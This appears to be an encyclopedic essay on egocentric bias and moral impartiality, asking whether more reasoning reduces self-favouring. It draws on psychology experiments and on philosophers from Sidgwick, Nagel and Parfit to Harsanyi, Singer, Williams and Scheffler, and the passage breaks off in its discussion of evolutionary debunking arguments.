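# Egocentric bias and impartiality: whether more reasoning reduces the privileging of one's own perspective

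## What egocentric bias and impartiality mean

Egocentric bias is the tendency to judge or choose as if one's own viewpoint or interests had special status. Moral impartiality, in its strictest form, is the opposite disposition, to count equal gains equally whoever receives them. Psychologists have found egocentric bias in memory, in guesses about other people's opinions, and in claims to credit and money. Philosophers from David Hume and Adam Smith onwards have argued about how far people morally ought to set aside their own position. Both groups have reason to ask whether greater intelligence or more reasoning weakens the bias.

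One view is that reasoning leads towards impartiality, because an agent who thinks the matter through finds no relevant difference between its own good and anyone else's. The opposing view is that agents use reasoning to serve whatever concerns they already have, so an egoist who reasons better only becomes more effective at pursuing its own good. Much of the disagreement depends on what "bias" and "reasoning" mean.

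### Egocentric, ethnocentric and anthropocentric bias

Psychologists often use "egocentric bias" to mean only errors of belief. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a review of research on how people work out what others can see, defines it as one's own privileged knowledge interfering with objective judgement of other people's experiences. People project their opinions, their personalities, the prices they would put on objects, and even their thirst onto others. A thirsty hiker who assumes that her companions must be thirsty too shows the bias in this narrow sense. The wider sense also covers choices, such as drinking the last of a shared bottle because she gives her own thirst more weight than theirs.

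Ethnocentric bias is the same privilege given to one's own ethnic, national or social group. Someone shows it if he donates after a flood at home but ignores a flood abroad that he knows is deadlier, solely because of where the victims live. Anthropocentric bias is the privilege given to humans over other sentient beings, as when a householder picks a glue trap because it costs slightly less than a trap that kills at once, without considering the mouse's hours of pain. Speciesism, a related term, means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. It also applies between animals, so a dog owner who is horrified by a dog's suffering might shrug at the same suffering in a pig.

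A person can have one of these biases without the others. A soldier who risks his life for his compatriots but disregards foreign lives has little egocentric bias but strong ethnocentric bias. Someone who campaigns for animals may have little bias toward humans but still show egocentric bias by claiming too much credit for the campaign. Evidence that reasoning reduces one bias is therefore weak evidence about the others.

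### An egocentric error: claiming too much of the work

The psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly published the classic demonstration of egocentric bias in 1979. They asked husbands and wives separately how much of the responsibility each bore for a list of household activities, then added the two answers together. The totals generally exceeded 100%, which meant that at least one partner had overestimated their share. The researchers could show this error without finding out how much each partner actually did.

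Vanity probably explains part of this overclaiming, but it cannot explain all of it, since the partners also claimed too much responsibility for unwelcome things such as starting arguments. Ross and Sicoly pointed to memory. Each partner was present for everything they did themselves but only some of what the other did, so examples of their own contributions come to mind more easily.

If that is right, overclaiming should get worse as the number of overlooked colleagues grows, as Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted in *Many hands make overlooked work*. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40* reports that in their research, members' claims added up to more than 140% in some teams of eight or more people. The excess shrank when students first estimated how much the others had contributed, and also when they counted their team-mates and listed them by name, which takes very little extra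 thought.

A 2024 experiment, *The contribution of sensory information asymmetry and bias of attribution*, isolates the same mechanism in judgements of effort. Participants rated tasks they performed as harder than tasks they watched, and the gap widened as the tasks became more difficult. They showed no tendency to explain their own behaviour more kindly than other people's. The extra information people get from doing a task rather than watching it was enough to produce the bias.

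Opinions follow a similar pattern. In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House found in four studies that people saw their own responses as relatively common and as revealing little about the personality of anyone who gave them. This bias doesn't require selfishness, since a generous person can also assume that most people think as she does.

### Misjudging others and giving them little weight

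Misjudgement of others is a false belief about what they think, feel, need or deserve, caused by starting from one's own case. Weight on others is how much another person's gain counts in a choice compared with an equal gain of one's own. It is 0 for an egoist and 1 for an impartial agent. Misjudging others and giving them a low weight can both lead to the same selfish-looking act.

Suppose that helping a stranger lowers the agent's well-being by 10 units and raises the stranger's by 30. If the agent gives the stranger's well-being a weight of *w* relative to its own, it helps when *w* × 30 is greater than 10, or when *w* exceeds one third. But the agent acts on its belief about how much the stranger will benefit, which may be wrong.

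| Weight on the stranger | Benefit as the agent believes it to be | Weighted benefit | Choice when helping costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 (too low) | 7.5 | refuses |
| 0.5 | 30 (correct) | 15 | helps |
| 0.2 | 30 (correct) | 6 | refuses |
| 0.2 | 60 (too high) | 12 | helps |

An agent with a weight of 0.5 refuses to help if it mistakenly thinks the stranger would gain only 15, but helps once someone corrects the figure. An agent with a weight of 0.2 refuses even when it knows all the facts, so only a change in its weight would lead it to help. An onlooker who sees only the two refusals cannot tell which one comes from a mistaken belief and which from a low weight.

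As the last row of the table shows, an agent that gives little weight to others' interests may help because it overestimates their need, then stop when it gets better information. Correcting an agent's beliefs brings its conduct into line with whatever weight it gives others, and this sometimes means less help. A rise or fall in giving after reflection therefore does not by itself show that people have changed how much weight they give to others.

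Error can also make an impartial agent behave like a partial one. Suppose a flatmate sincerely wants to divide a prize in proportion to work done, but remembers doing 60% of the work when she did 45%. She will take more than her share even though she gives everyone's interests equal weight, and she may well hand back the difference if her flatmates kept records.

In experiments reported in *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006), participants had to decide how to divide a scarce resource fairly. According to *When we expect selfish behavior*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, the researchers asked half of them how much it would be fair for them to take, and led the other half to think about the other parties first. Those who considered the others first made less egocentric judgements, saying that a smaller share for themselves was fair, but then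 took more.

This result could mean that perspective taking corrected a belief but left people giving the same low weight to others. The same researchers suggested another explanation in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006). Thinking about other people's viewpoints can prompt cynical theories about how those people will behave, particularly in competition. Someone who expects others to take more than their share may do so first, in self-defence. On that account, perspective taking replaced one belief with another, and how much people took reveals little about the weight they give others. To measure that weight, an experimenter has to fix, or at least record, what participants expect others to do.

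### Why partiality is not by definition an error

Partiality means giving extra weight to oneself or to people close to oneself. Whether it counts as bias depends on the standard it is judged by. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the examples of a coin, which is biased relative to the standard set by fair coins, and a referee, who is biased relative to the norm of impartiality that comes with the job.

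Misjudgement is measured against the truth, a standard hardly anyone disputes. The stranger gains 30, so an agent who believes the gain is 15 is wrong. There is no agreed correct figure for the weight an agent should give to a stranger's good. Rational egoism, the view that each person has reason to promote only his or her own good, sets the weight at 0. Universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than any other's from the point of view of the universe, sets it at 1 if agents are to choose by it. Most people's moral opinions lie somewhere between and vary with who the other person is.

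The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) says that "bias" and "prejudice" are loaded terms because they imply that it is right to exclude the consideration in question. It recommends starting from the philosopher Bernard Gert's purely formal notion of impartiality. On Gert's analysis, a person is impartial only with regard to some group and in some respect, meaning that what she does in that respect is not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. A professor may be impartial among job candidates, and among her five children in the care she gives them, while putting her children far ahead of everybody else's, and few people would call her a biased mother. Formal impartiality also need not be moral. Someone who picks an accountant purely for her own advantage may still be impartial about the accountants' age and sex.

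Philosophers who defend partiality towards friends and family disagree about what justifies it. Bernard Williams appealed to personal projects. He thought some of these were so central to a person's identity that without them the person would have no reason to go on living, or to be moral. Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler locate the justification in the relationship itself. Simon Keller locates it in facts about the friend or child, and argues that the relationship only enables those facts to count as reasons for this particular agent. These defences do not automatically extend to nations or species. Williams and T. M. Scanlon thought that a shared humanity can matter somewhat as kinship does, whereas Peter Singer compares preferring one's own species to preferring one's own ethnic group.

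In *The ethical credentials of partiality*, John Cottingham argues that an impartial spectator who aims only to maximise human welfare could decide to enslave or eliminate people he ranks as inferior. If he is right, a weight of 1 does not guarantee good conduct. Cottingham also argues that an ethics of virtue built on openly partial principles can still provide good reasons for respecting everyone.

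Kelly allows that morality and rationality sometimes require bias, and he distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word from an innocuous one that implies no criticism. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocuous sense. The dispute matters here because psychologists easily move from measuring partiality to treating it as a fault. They can measure how much people favour their own children, but they need a moral argument as well as the data to call those people "biased" if that means "mistaken".

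According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keller and Sarah Stroud dispute even the standard of truth, holding that friendship calls for thinking better of a friend than of a stranger on the same evidence. This exception is narrow. No one argues that marriage obliges the couples in Ross and Sicoly's study to misjudge their own shares of the housework.

### What "more reasoning" can mean

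People who say that reasoning makes agents less self-centred may have any of several things in mind.

Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests and similar measures assess. Marilyn Friedman and Margaret Urban Walker, who are critics of impartial ethics, object that traditional theories require knowledge and imagination beyond ordinary people, such as the ability to take up everyone's viewpoint at once. If they are right about the difficulty, people with greater cognitive ability should come closer to knowing what impartiality demands, though whether they want to comply is a separate matter.

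Time spent reasoning varies independently of ability, so a brilliant person may decide in two seconds. More time also doesn't guarantee a more open inquiry, because a person can spend all of it gathering support for an opinion they already hold, a habit psychologists call myside bias.

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. It gives an agent a motive to correct misjudgements that hinder its goals. The agent with a weight of 0.5 would want to know that the stranger gains 30, and even a complete egoist benefits from knowing what other people think and need, if only to predict their behaviour or sell them something. But instrumental rationality gives the agent no comparable motive to raise the weight. "Intelligence" means instrumental rationality in the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with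 almost any final goal.

Responsiveness to moral reasons means recognising such reasons and acting on them. A successful swindler may be highly able, plan for months and choose effective means, yet lack this responsiveness entirely. People can also recognise moral reasons without acting on them. Research on implicit bias suggests that people who sincerely believe they are judging impartially are often fooling themselves, so having a correct theory of impartiality may not change how they act very much.

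Using this last sense to answer the question risks circular reasoning. If being more rational includes being more responsive to moral reasons, and morality demands impartiality, then more rational agents are more impartial by definition. Theorists of the ideal observer, an imagined judge who knows all the relevant facts and makes no errors of inference, faced the same problem. The observer's verdicts are more trustworthy if the observer is also wise, but if "ideal" means "always judges rightly", the theory can't help anyone find out what is right. For the claim that better reasoning leads to impartiality to be worth testing, it has to define better reasoning without referring to impartiality.

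Philosophical arguments, including those that start from evolution, can help establish whether premises that egoists or partialists already accept commit them to giving others more weight. Theories of superintelligent agents can help establish whether great skill at achieving goals requires giving others any particular weight. Comparisons of people by cognitive ability can show whether ability and impartiality are correlated. Experiments that vary how much people reason can show whether reasoning changes impartiality, though usually over minutes. Ethics teaching provides evidence over months and history over centuries, but both mix the effects of reasoning with those of many other causes. Researchers can directly vary how much language models reason, though these models acquired their habits of judgement through training.

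## Arguments that reason requires impartiality

Philosophers who think that reason leads to impartiality need a premise that egoists and partialists already accept, or would accept on reflection. Consistency is the natural candidate because anyone who reasons has some commitment to it, but a person can be consistent while giving other people's interests any weight, including none.

### Coherent preferences at any weight

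Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by adding its own well-being to *w* times a stranger's, where *w* is a fixed number from 0 to 1. Every outcome gets a single score, so the agent can compare any two outcomes and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average score, it also satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory. No series of trades that it accepts one by one can leave it worse off by its own ranking. This is true whether *w* is 0, 0.3 or 1.

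Moral consistency also requires people to treat like cases alike. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. There must be some difference in their natures or circumstances that could reasonably justify the difference in treatment.

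The principle rules out a man who thinks that he alone may break promises, but not an egoist who says that everyone ought to pursue their own good, since he allows others what he allows himself. It also permits a rule that everyone may count a stranger's good at 0.3 times their own. Sidgwick acknowledged that the principle gives no complete guidance and only puts the burden of proof on someone who treats another person in a way he would complain about if he were treated that way himself.

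### From "my good" to "the good"

Sidgwick looked for the missing premise in how parts relate to wholes, starting with a single life. A person's good on the whole is made up of goods at different times. His axiom of prudence holds that a moment's coming later is not in itself a reason to care less about it. People may still prefer a present good because the future one is uncertain. But a guaranteed benefit of 10 today is not better than a guaranteed benefit of 12 next year just because it comes sooner.

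He then treated the good of all human or sentient beings as a whole, with individual lives as its parts. He argued that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case, and that a rational being has to aim at good generally rather than at a particular part of it. He concluded that each person has a duty of benevolence to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller or where they are less able to know or achieve it. These exceptions concern only the size and likelihood of the benefit, so when those are equal, another person's good counts as much as one's own.

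The argument depends on how the claim about importance connects with the claim about what to aim at. In *Utilitarianism and Egoism in Sidgwickian Ethics*, Robert Shaver discusses a reading by David Phillips that separates the two claims and makes the one about aims true by definition. If "good generally" just means what every rational being has to aim at, an egoist can accept the definition and still deny that his happiness, or anyone's, is good in that sense.

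Sidgwick thought he could argue with an egoist who says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, for instance because nature designed him to seek it. Such an egoist has to admit that his happiness is no larger a part of universal good than someone else's equal happiness. But Sidgwick found no argument that could move an egoist to impartiality if he says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. A utilitarian can still show this second egoist that helping others often increases his own happiness. That may change his conduct a good deal, but he will be helping others only as a means and will still give their happiness no weight for its own sake.

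In the last chapter of the book, Sidgwick wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he could not see how to prove that it should not be fundamental in deciding what it is rational to pursue. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a guide to the *Methods* suggests that he was using this distinction to argue that egoism is plausible. Shaver (2020), in *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage*, reads him as making the smaller point that separate individuals exist, which Schopenhauer denied. On Shaver's reading, the passage defends something egoism presupposes, but an impartialist could accept all of it.

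G. E. Moore tried to rule out egoism in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He complained that Sidgwick never defined phrases such as "the ultimate rational end for himself". Moore thought that happiness can belong to one person but its goodness cannot. In his view, if my happiness is good, it is good without qualification, and everyone has a reason to promote it. The egoist can answer that he is talking about reasons, which can coherently belong to particular people, as debts do. For example, a woman who owes her bank £100 has a reason to pay that her neighbour lacks.

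Many other philosophers attacked egoism in the decades after Sidgwick. In *The Decline of Egoism*, Shaver considers most of their arguments poor but defends one, which he calls the grounds objection. It holds that facts other than the agent's self-interest can justify an action and sometimes make it right. For example, the fact that a child will otherwise drown seems to give a man a reason to pull the child from a pond, whatever he gets out of it. This is a strong reply to strict egoism, though it relies on a judgement about cases and not on consistency. It also shows only that the weight on others should be above 0, so someone who accepts it could still settle at 0.2.

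Sidgwick ended up with what he called the dualism of practical reason. He accepted benevolence as self-evident but also held that sacrificing one's own happiness to any other end is irrational. Where the two principles conflict, reason requires both a weight of 0 and a weight of 1, rather than a compromise at 0.5, and provides no way to choose between them. Sidgwick did not expect conflicts to be rare, since utilitarian morality demands more self-sacrifice than common sense does, and social pressure often works against those who practise it. Brad Hooker (2016) notes in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* that removing the conflict would take a divine agent who rewards and punishes.

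Sidgwick called this "the profoundest problem in Ethics", as George Roberts notes in *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*. By Sidgwick's standards the problem also threatens his axioms, because one of his tests for self-evident propositions was that they should not contradict each other. At least one of the two principles must therefore be given up. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) would reject egoism because evolution explains its appeal. Roger Crisp once defended the dualism, but in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025) he leans towards their side.

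Sidgwick's dualism is evidence against the idea that enough reflection plainly leads to impartiality, though weak evidence, since it is only one philosopher's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes the *Methods* as in many ways the culmination of classical utilitarianism. Sidgwick wanted to show that morality is fully rational and revised the book through several editions, yet he still thought that a clear-headed egoist had made no mistake.

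### Other people and one's own future

Sidgwick noticed that an egoist's challenge can be turned on the egoist. If it makes sense to ask "Why should I sacrifice my own happiness for someone else's greater happiness?", it also makes sense to ask "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" Thomas Nagel built an argument on this parallel in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970).

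Suppose a woman will have a severe toothache next month unless she sees a dentist today. She feels no pain now and has no present desire that the visit would satisfy. Nagel thinks she has a reason to go anyway, because the reason she will have next month already applies to her. To deny this, she would have to treat the present as the only time that is fully real, which Nagel calls dissociation from one's own future.

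Nagel extends this argument from times to persons. A prudent woman sees the present as one time among others that are equally real, and she can also see herself as one person among equally real others. He hopes to establish pure altruism, which *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter in Adrian Piper's study of rationality, describes as one person's interest directly influencing another's actions simply because that interest gives the other a reason to act.

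Nagel's argument for impartiality concerns the judgements people make about their own reasons. When a man whose foot is trapped under a car judges that he has a reason to get the car moved, he accepts a justification for wanting it moved. He can also describe the scene without saying which person he is: there is a man with a trapped foot, a driver standing nearby and a car. If he finds no justification in this description for wanting the car moved, part of his first-person judgement is missing from it, although the facts are the same. Nagel calls this practical solipsism, which Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains as the view that one is more real than other people. Nagel argues that to avoid it, the man has to accept reasons that still hold in the impersonal description, and these apply to the driver as much as to him.

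Nagel also appeals to the familiar question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If the driver shrugged and walked away, the man would resent it, not just dislike it. Resentment seems to involve the thought that the driver had a reason to help. If the driver had one, the man would have the same reason in the driver's position.

The egoist can accept that other people are fully real and still reject the conclusion. She can say, from no particular viewpoint, that each person has a reason to promote his or her own good. She must know which person she is before she can act on this, but the same is true in football. Anyone in the stadium can recognize that each team has a reason to score in the other's goal, yet a player must know which team he plays for before he can act on it. A consistent egoist can also give up resentment and simply try to make the driver help.

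Nagel needs the impersonal judgement to include acceptance of a justification, so that it can motivate anyone who makes it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* challenges this requirement by questioning whether he can show that practical solipsism is a real condition and not just a way of speaking that people could avoid by rewording their principles. The requirement also comes very close to assuming that genuine reasons are reasons for everyone, which the egoist denies.

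In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel accepted that some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they can't be fully stated without referring to the person who has them. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to train for it, but a stranger has no comparable reason to help him. Pain, however, still gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. Nagel also accepted special obligations to family and limits on what one may do to others, even for a good result. His revised view supports a strong concern for other people's suffering but leaves people a good deal of room to live their own lives.

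Christine Korsgaard objects to dividing reasons into agent-relative and agent-neutral ones. She argues that values are intersubjective and depend on the structure of relations between people. On her view, other people have real claims on us, but those claims do not come from an impersonal viewpoint. This lets a partialist take others seriously without accepting that everyone counts equally in every choice.

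### Neutral about time, partial about persons

Derek Parfit used the parallel between times and persons differently. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued against the self-interest theory, according to which each person has most reason to do whatever would make his or her own life go best as a whole. The theory is neutral about time but not about persons, so it can be attacked from two sides, as a simplified version of the dispute shows.

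| View | Weight on own good now | Weight on own good later | Weight on another's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the present only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interest theory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impartiality | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Parfit objects that the self-interest theory takes half of each opponent's position, since it lets people favor themselves over others but not the present over the future. If a self-interest theorist ignores another person's pain because it "is not mine", someone who cares only about the present can ignore his own future pain because it "is not mine now". If the theorist replies that a mere difference in time cannot matter, an impartialist can say the same about a mere difference between persons.

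The egoist's best reply appeals to compensation. A woman who gives up 10 today to gain 30 next year will be there to enjoy the 30. If she gives up 10 so that a stranger gains 30, nobody compensates her. Parfit answered that the later gain doesn't benefit her at the time she makes the sacrifice. David Brink, defending the egoist on this point, argues that the agents who deliberate and act persist through time, so it makes sense to add up costs and benefits over a whole life. This seems a reasonable explanation of why differences between times might matter less than differences between people, but it doesn't show that other people's interests should get a weight of 0.

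An egoist who finds Parfit's charge persuasive may also give up neutrality about time and keep his partiality about persons. Or he may adopt what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which people have reason to pursue what they care about now. In some versions of that theory, only concerns that would survive informed reflection count. Whether people have a reason to help strangers could then depend on whether they care about them. Parfit's charge can therefore lead an egoist to abandon egoism without making him more impartial.

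Parfit's deeper argument is about personal identity. In his thought experiment, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with the man's memories, intentions and character. The man cannot be identical to both, since they are two people. Yet his relation to each includes everything it would have included if only one had woken up, and most people would say he had survived in that case. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, rather than identity. Continuity and connectedness consist of links of memory, intention and character.

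Connectedness comes in degrees, so a boy who starts smoking may have only weak links to the man who will fall ill fifty years later. Parfit came to believe that no further fact, such as a soul, makes all the stages of a life equally and fully one's own. In a passage that Crisp quotes, Parfit says that the difference between his life and other people's remains but is smaller.

Crisp sees no obvious reason why an egoist should be persuaded by this. If a person is a connected series of experiences, the egoist can say that rationality requires making that series go as well as possible. The egoist can even give equal weight to every part of it, however weak the links between youth and old age.

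Suppose he is persuaded, and decides that his weak connection to himself at seventy justifies a weight of only 0.4. He now has less reason to stop smoking. His weight on strangers is still 0, because a weaker connection to his future self does not connect him to anyone else. To reach impartiality, he would have to accept what Parfit called the extreme claim, that without a deep further fact nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future. Parfit thought people could defensibly accept or reject this claim.

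A more radical view, which Crisp associates with Buddhism and finds more plausible than he once did, denies that there are lasting selves. It threatens egoism more directly, because "good for me" may no longer refer to anyone. But Crisp observes that this view tends to replace talk of actions and reasons with talk of better or worse events. An impartial ranking of outcomes might survive, but no lasting agent would be obliged to act on it.

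### An observer who might be anyone

The economist John Harsanyi approached impartiality through decisions under risk. In papers published in 1953 and 1955, he imagined an observer who ranks social arrangements with an equal chance of ending up as each person affected. Suppose only two people are affected and they can have either of these options.

| Option | First person | Second person | Average for an observer with an equal chance of being either |
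|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The observer ranks B first. Someone who knows he is the first person and cares only about himself prefers A, because 9 is more than 6. If he gives the second person's good a weight of *w*, he values A at 9 + *w* and B at 6 + 6*w*, so he prefers B once *w* is greater than 0.6. In this case he can agree with the observer without being fully impartial, but he has to care about the second person a good deal.

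The observer has an equal chance of being each person, however many there are, and so ranks arrangements by average well-being. This assumes that one can compare well-being between people. The observer also has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, since a quiet life that suits one person may bore another.

Harsanyi's observer does not object to inequality in itself. If the first person would get 12 under A, the average rises to 6.5 and the observer prefers A, even though the second person still gets only 1. The choosers in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) also don't know who they will be, but Rawls argued that they should not rely on probabilities and should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would therefore choose B in both cases. People who agree to be impartial can still disagree about what impartiality requires.

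But expected utility theory does not require the first person to take up the observer's position, because his preference for A satisfies the same axioms. Taking up that position would mean ignoring who he is, which is the most relevant fact he has, and people who ignore relevant information ordinarily make worse decisions. Harsanyi used the observer to explain what moral preferences are, and he distinguished them from the personal preferences that guide most of a person's choices. His account shows people who already want to judge morally how to do it, but it does not give them a reason to want to.

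People who are really uncertain about their future position can make the same choice without any moral concern. Suppose two business partners sign a contract before either knows who will end up in the better position. Both might choose B out of self-interest, and the one who turned out to be the first person would prefer A again if he could still change the terms. Veil-of-ignorance experiments ask people to imagine not knowing their own position, so researchers have to ask whether a participant who chooses B is giving more weight to others or just gambling as someone who thinks he might be anyone.

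### Justifying oneself in public

The first person may need the second person to agree, which gives him a more practical reason to look beyond his own position. "I prefer A because I get 9" will not persuade someone who would get 1. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argued that reasoning starts to push people towards impartiality when they have to justify themselves to others.

Singer imagines reasoning beings who live in a group and have to defend their conduct to it. A person who takes more than the others cannot satisfy them by saying it benefits him, because they have no reason to accept that. He has to offer a disinterested reason, one that would apply equally if someone else were in his place. Once he accepts that standard, he can see that his interests are one set among many and do not matter more because they are his. Singer thinks the reasoning then continues by its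 own logic. He compares it to stepping onto an escalator without knowing where it will end, and to mathematics, which began with simple counting and led to results nobody had foreseen or needed.

A partialist can stop following Singer's argument before it reaches full impartiality. "Parents may put their own children first" is a disinterested reason in Singer's sense, because every parent can offer and accept it. Singer would ask what justifies that rule, and would accept a justification that appeals to the good of everyone affected. A partialist may think that the rule needs no deeper justification, or that it follows from the value of being a parent.

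People also don't always act on the arguments they make in public. A clever egoist can argue in disinterested terms when others are listening and pursue his own good the rest of the time. Greater skill in reasoning may even help him find a respectable-sounding principle for what he already wanted to do. Singer's argument is stronger against people who sincerely want their conduct to be justifiable, but they have already accepted much of what the argument was meant to establish.

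The hardest problem is who belongs in the audience for a justification. Slave owners may feel obliged to justify themselves to other slave owners but not to the people they enslave. Infants, pigs and people not yet born cannot demand a justification from anyone. If people commit to disinterested reasons only because they need others' agreement, the commitment covers only those whose agreement they need.

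Singer answers that the reasons do not depend on who is listening. Someone who admits that "because it benefits me" carries no special authority should see that "because it benefits us" has the same defect when outsiders are harmed. From an impartial standpoint, their tribe and their species are each one group among many. Anyone who accepts this point about themselves but not about their group has to identify a relevant difference.

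This challenges ethnocentric and anthropocentric bias but, like Sidgwick's principle about like cases, it only shifts the burden of proof. A defender of the group may think he can meet that burden, for instance by citing shared institutions or a history of mutual help. These reasons justify some favouritism towards compatriots, but they do much less to justify causing outsiders serious harm for a small gain. Whether such reasoning has actually widened moral concern is a question for historians.

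### The case for partiality

The most serious opponents of impartiality defend common-sense morality, not egoism. Hooker describes common-sense morality as a mix of prohibitions on acts such as stealing and lying, duties of special concern for family and friends, a general duty to do good and prevent disasters, and permission to give one's own good somewhat more or less weight than the good of others. Someone who lives by it may have to give up a great deal, for example to care for an elderly parent.

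Samuel Scheffler made the permission to favour oneself precise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) by letting people multiply their own losses by some number when they decide whether to help. If the number is 3, a person may refuse to accept a loss of 10 unless the stranger would gain more than 30. This is the same threshold as giving the stranger's gain one third of the weight of one's own loss. The permission is optional, so a person who accepts the loss anyway does nothing wrong.

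Bernard Williams believed that impartial theories misdescribe what it is to care about someone. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he considered a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might want the man to reason that she is his wife and that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams replied that this would be "one thought too many", because the wife might reasonably hope that her husband's only thought would be that she was his wife. He believed that a morality that made people seek impartial approval for such deep attachments would undermine the lives it was supposed to guide.

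In later work, including *Morality and Reasonable Partiality* (2010), Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake, such as a friendship, partly means seeing the other person's needs as giving one reasons to act that a stranger's similar needs do not. Suppose someone says he values a friendship deeply but has no more reason to visit his sick friend than to visit any other patient. He seems to value only the pleasure or usefulness of the friendship, if he values it at all. Scheffler concludes that relationships really do give people such reasons, unless people are mistaken to value them in this way.

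A father who accepts this argument may know exactly how much another child needs help and still think he has a stronger reason to help his own. Sidgwick said it is not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends equally on us. Crisp calls Sidgwick's claim somewhat remarkable and suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality.

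Impartialists reply that they can accept most of this behaviour and explain it better. Sidgwick wrote that even a person who aims at universal good should mainly look after a limited number of people, generally those closest to him. Suppose that parents know their own children better, so an evening of a parent's attention gives his own child 10 units of well-being but someone else's child only 4. Two parents who each stay with their own child produce 20 units, while two who swap children produce 8. Parents who weigh everyone's well-being equally would therefore stay with their own children, though to an onlooker this might look like partiality.

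An impartialist can also explain why the husband should not stop to calculate. Sidgwick allowed that aiming directly at the good of all is not always the best way to achieve it. People who love particular others may do more good over a lifetime than people who try to love everyone equally. If so, there is an impartial justification for encouraging the husband's love, and he doesn't need to think of that justification when he jumps into the water.

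Impartialists disagree about how much authority to give partial rules. Hooker reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that people should make decisions by rules and that rules should form public morality, but still judge whether an act is right by whether it produces the most good. Hooker thinks this is hard to sustain, because if nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules, there are strong reasons to let those rules determine right and wrong too. A mother who follows a generally beneficial rule of putting her children first would then do nothing wrong, even when breaking it would do more good.

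The impartial justification for favouring one's own children is limited because it depends on how much good the favouritism does, which varies. If the money for a holiday would give a man's own children 10 units of well-being but could give a distant child 100, his knowing his own children better is no longer enough to justify the holiday. A rule that always let him choose the holiday would be difficult to defend on impartial grounds. Impartialists can justify much of ordinary family life, but probably less favouritism than most people in rich countries practise.

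Williams and Scheffler would object to the impartialist's justification even where they agree with the recommendation. They think the husband has reason to save his wife because of who she is to him, and that this would remain true even if husbands like him did slightly less good overall. The impartialist thinks such a reason must ultimately be justified by everyone's good. Neither side has derived its position from premises the other has to accept, so two people could reason carefully, agree on who would benefit and by how much, and still weigh a stranger's interests differently.

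## The evolutionary argument against egoism and its limits

Egoists and impartialists both say that their principle seems self-evident on careful reflection. If neither side can derive its principle from premises the other accepts, we might ask where the two intuitions came from. An evolutionary debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because evolution would have produced it whether or not it was true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use such an argument against egoism. They think natural selection explains why people feel entitled to put themselves first, but not why anyone believes that everyone's good matters equally.

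### What a debunking argument can take away

Suppose a woman looks at her watch, concludes that it is ten past four, and then discovers that the watch stopped yesterday. It may still be ten past four, but she no longer has any reason to think so.

Debunking arguments in ethics have the same limit, as Kahane (2014) stresses in *Evolution and Impartiality*. They cannot show that a moral principle is false, but they can remove people's justification for believing it by tracing the belief to a process unconnected with its truth. People may then find support for the principle from another source, just as the woman can ask a passer-by for the time.

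A debunker has to show that the cause of the belief would have produced it even if the belief were false. Showing that the belief has a cause is not enough, since every belief has causes. A pedestrian believes that a bus is coming because light from the bus reaches his eyes, and this makes his belief more trustworthy, because he would not have formed it without the bus.

Egoism is vulnerable to the evolutionary argument because its defenders have little to rely on except its apparent self-evidence. Sidgwick accepted it mainly because it seemed self-evident on reflection. If that appearance is no evidence for egoism, its defenders need another argument, and philosophers have offered few.

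### Street's dilemma for moral realists

The best-known evolutionary debunking argument, in Street's (2006) *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, is directed at realism about value, including moral realism, rather than at egoism. Realists in Street's sense hold that some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes, including those people would have after reflection. Such a realist might say that parents ought to feed their children even if nobody, after any amount of thought, would care whether children ate.

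Street starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. People could in principle have believed that they owe more to strangers than to their own children, or that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, but creatures with those values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of these tendencies. For example, they help others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

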